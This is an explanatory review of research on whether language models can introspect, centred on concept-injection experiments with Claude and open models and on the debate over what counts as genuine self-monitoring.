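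A strong enough injection makes a model talk about the concept. In 2024 Anthropic showed the public a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, this version seemed to become aware of its obsession only after it had mentioned the bridge repeatedly. Lindsey wanted to rule out such cases, so he counted a report as introspective only if it met four conditions:

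- *Accuracy*: the model describes its state correctly.
- *Grounding*: the description depends on that state.
- *Internality*: the state affects the description from inside the model, not by way of text the model has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers something about its state before it reports it, and does not simply turn the state into words.

His example for the last condition is a model that an injection has pushed toward the word "love". If someone asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because the injection has made that word likely. The answer is accurate and grounded, but the model has not recognized anything. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detected an injected thought at all. A push toward the word "bread" doesn't by itself explain a "yes" to that question. In *Mechanisms of Introspective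 Awareness*, Uzay Macar and colleagues report a similar argument from Morris and Plunkett, who consider detection the strongest existing test because the vector has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

### What Claude noticed

Lindsey told each model that he could inject thoughts and would do so on some trials. He counted a trial as a success only if the model answered coherently, said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time when he used the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the publicly released Anthropic models claimed to detect an injected thought.

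Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and very strong ones produced garbled text. In one failure, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then added that the ocean remained calm, so the injection was influencing its answer even as it denied noticing one. Even the successes contained details that Lindsey could not check, such as that the thought felt intrusive. The model also noticed injections less often without the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

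Another experiment tested whether a model can tell what it meant to say. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked it for the word that came to mind, and replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. But if he injected the vector for "bread" into the activations for the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often. Injecting the vector after the answer did not have this effect. The model was therefore relying partly on activations from before the word appeared, which can't be recovered by rereading the conversation and may have indicated what it was about to say.

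This test is closer to everyday introspection, since models disown planted words even when nobody has altered their activations. An alteration can also mislead them. After accepting "bread", the model invented a reason for having thought of it, much as people explained choosing a photograph they had not chosen. The test worked best at a layer just over halfway through the model, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey took this difference as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms, and found no evidence of a general ability to examine their own states.

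Lindsey ran these experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% figure may not hold for newer Claude models. Researchers outside Anthropic can't alter Claude's activations, so most later studies have used open models, some of them newer than Opus 4.1. Anthropic's researchers have since altered the activations of Sonnet 4.5, mainly to find out which of its internal states it can put into words.

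### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the unaltered control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. A model with a 5% false alarm rate would still raise no false alarms in 30 trials about one time in five. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the tested layers, counting only coherent answers.

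| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the models had partly identified the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "butter" for "bread". "Apple" seems to be a typical word for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when asked only to name a word. Llama hardly ever names "apple" in reply to that request, and Lederman and Mahowald can't explain why it was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

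They also found ways to change how often the models named the concept without changing detection as much. In one experiment, they included the concept word in the conversation as a clue. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. The timing of Qwen's guesses fits this pattern, with wrong ones coming about 12 words into its answers and correct ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

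Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying its content. The continuing injection then makes the right word more likely as the model writes. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people fill in explanations afterward. If Claude works the same way, then when it answers correctly in Lindsey's experiment, it may detect the injection by introspection but probably does not name the concept that way.

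The content of an injection still affects whether a model notices it. Macar and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 27B detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never. This is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion, because a model can detect some injected concepts more often than others without being able to identify which one was injected.

### Whether an injection just makes models say yes

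Unaltered controls show that a model doesn't say "yes" by default, but not whether the injection itself pushes it toward "yes". To check this, researchers inject a concept and ask an unrelated question whose answer is no. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that injections pushed Llama 3.1 8B toward "yes" just as strongly when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater as when they asked about an injected thought. The two effects correlated at .999 across layers and injection strengths. A "yes" from this model is therefore no evidence that it detected the injection, though the researchers accept that larger models may not have this problem.

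Larger models do better on such questions. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers from Opus 4.1, and Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B said people can breathe underwater in only 0.4% of trials. But Qwen did worse on false claims that more closely resembled the original question. At one setting, after a prompt saying that the researcher might make it feel as though it had hands, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt this way. It also agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it accepted either claim. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had been injected, which it had no evidence for, as to report its own injection. The raw detection rates are therefore too high, and a better measure is how far they exceed the rates at which the model accepts these false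 claims.

Lederman and Mahowald first took the difference between a model's answers about itself and its answers about another model as evidence that it has direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in this when they noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they made the prompt about the model itself equally long, detection in the early layers fell to a similar level. Some difference remained when they used a short prompt about another model, but they no longer consider it conclusive.

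Macar and colleagues have better evidence that detection is more than a push toward "yes". If a vector worked only by pushing the model toward "yes", the opposite vector should push it away. They took 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the concepts in each pair, once in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model detected the injection in both directions.

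### What second-order representation would add

Singh and colleagues accept that models may be detecting something but deny that this is introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires both privileged access and *second-order* representation. Second-order representation means that the model represents something about its own representations, such as that one of them has been altered.

Singh and colleagues found that some earlier tests do not show privileged access. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some labeled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, as if it knew its own activations, but simple classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained on the words alone, before any layer of the model had processed them, did as well or better. In another test, a model had to predict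 how strongly it held a belief, such as that the capital of France is Paris, after reading that it was Rome. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" did at least as well. In one version of this task, the classifier was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma 3.

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text stays the same. But injection puts a model in an unusual state, so it might say "yes" just because of the strangeness. To separate the effects of injection and strangeness, Singh and colleagues told some models in the prompt that they were obsessed with a concept, without altering their activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these prompts as injections. When the researchers added an answer option for a manipulated prompt, Llama still mostly chose injection and scored close to chance, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

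The models evidently can't tell where the strangeness comes from, but they may still notice it, just as a man can know he is dizzy without knowing whether he is ill or has been drugged. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could monitor its own states without knowing their source, and say that it could also identify the source without monitoring anything.

Their main argument therefore rests on second-order representation, which they explain by comparing two kinds of computer program. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a *reflective* program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A language model's judgment that a movie review is positive depends on its activations, as all its answers do, but nobody calls that judgment introspection. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations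 passes a fixed limit. It might detect injections reliably, but it would not represent its activations as altered. A model with real self-monitoring could give the same answers, so accuracy alone can't show which kind of system produced them.

This is a fair demand on anyone who claims that models monitor themselves. Lindsey sets a similar condition and says his experiments provide only indirect evidence that it is met. The demand would be too strict as a definition of all introspection, because it takes a side in an old dispute. Sartre thought a man who is counting is aware of counting without a second mental state directed at it, and Evans thought people can report a belief by considering the world. Singh and colleagues acknowledge other views of introspection and limit their criticism to the strong one.

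The demand is also stricter than trust requires. A car's oil warning light can be worth trusting even though the car has no concept of oil, as long as it comes on when the oil is low. By that standard, the program with the fixed limit gives a good report, but it can report only one thing. A model that could represent many of its own states might answer questions it wasn't built or trained to answer, and it would need that ability to explain its reasoning.

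### What happens inside the model

Singh and colleagues suggest looking inside models for a monitoring process that is separate from the processing it monitors. Macar and colleagues had already traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. They found features they call gates, which are most active when nobody has injected anything and push the model toward answering "no". Hundreds of thousands of other features, mostly in the layers just after the injection, each respond weakly to certain kinds of change. As these become more active, they suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes".

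When the researchers kept the injection but reset the gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They then began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, and asked it to complete the sentence. The model still named the right concept 46% of the time, down from 58% before the reset. Detecting a change and naming it therefore depend on largely different parts of the model, as Lederman and Mahowald had argued. The detection mechanism is far more complicated than checking whether activations exceed a fixed size. But it works by adding up many small signs of abnormality until they outweigh a default "no", which may not require the model to represent anything as a state of its own.

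The ability to report injections accurately came from later training. Before that, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. The researchers also compared several stages of training in another model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Learning to imitate good answers did not help it tell whether an injection had occurred, but learning to prefer better answers over worse ones did, although this training was not designed to teach it about injections.

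Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from none to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points, even for concepts not used to train it, and caused no false alarms. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) tested a Qwen model that answered only after the injection had stopped. Macar and colleagues report that its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt explained how introspection might work in a language model. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no usable information about the change.

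In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed a model ten labeled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. Instead of answering yes or no, the model had to name the affected position or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of its answer, so it could not use anything it had already written. On average, Gemma 3 12B found the right position 66% of the time, Qwen3-4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%, compared with 10% for random guessing. These figures are favorable because the researchers had kept the 300 concepts that each model located best. The results also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials with no injection.

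In all three models, the researchers found two groups of *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. A group of 32 heads affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. When the 32 heads had their normal values, the model tended to answer "none", meaning that nothing had happened, even when the later heads carried information about the location.

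Zou and colleagues reject Singh and colleagues' contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They argue that noticing an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route and does not simply translate it into words. The two groups agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over how strictly to define "introspection", as researchers did in the earlier dispute about temperature.

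Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard it is to locate an injection. They had OLMo 3 32B read nine short sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to answer the same question from the model's activations. The table compares the model and the probe at different points in the model's training. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

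| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model's activations clearly contained the location, but its answers did not reflect it. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even before training, when the model's weights were random. An injection therefore leaves a trace that spreads through the network without any self-monitoring, and a model may only need to learn to connect that trace to an answer.

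The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which learned from 288 labeled examples while the model received none. The injection was four times as large as a typical activation. When the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. Rubin and colleagues add that the model may not use the same signals as the probe. Their results don't conflict with Macar and colleagues' finding that models need later training to detect injections, because in this task the model could not answer that nothing had changed, so a habit of saying "yes" could not distort its answers.

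### From planted states to ordinary reasoning

In these experiments, some models' reports change when their activations are altered and the text stays the same. This refutes the claim that a model's statements about itself can only repeat what people have written or draw on the conversation. But a planted concept is unusually easy to notice because it is strong, sudden and unrelated to the conversation, whereas an implicit premise normally fits the situation and has often influenced the thinker for a long time. A mechanism that detects unusual thoughts would not alert the man who treats his sister's silence as a sign of anger, because that thought is not unusual for him.

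Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied states that arise without injection. They looked for activation patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that make the model ready to say a particular word, now or later. They found that a small, changing set of these patterns also takes part in the model's reasoning, but most of its processing lies outside the set. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with colleagues, mention a trial in which the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence. Patterns for 9 and then 7 appeared in the set, though the model wrote neither number. By contrast, a model's running count of the characters in a line, which it uses to decide when to start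 a new one, stays outside the set unless the model is asked for it.

Some intermediate results of ordinary reasoning are therefore in a form that the model could report. A report based on them could still be wrong about what the model is doing. In another experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Its report was based on a real internal state, but a different state kept its writing in Spanish.

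Dehaene and Naccache distinguish self-monitoring from having information available for reasoning and speech, and they see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. To test whether a model can report an ordinary premise, researchers would have to change a rule or belief the model is using, as Anthropic's researchers did with one of Claude's features for addition, and then check whether the model's explanation changes too.
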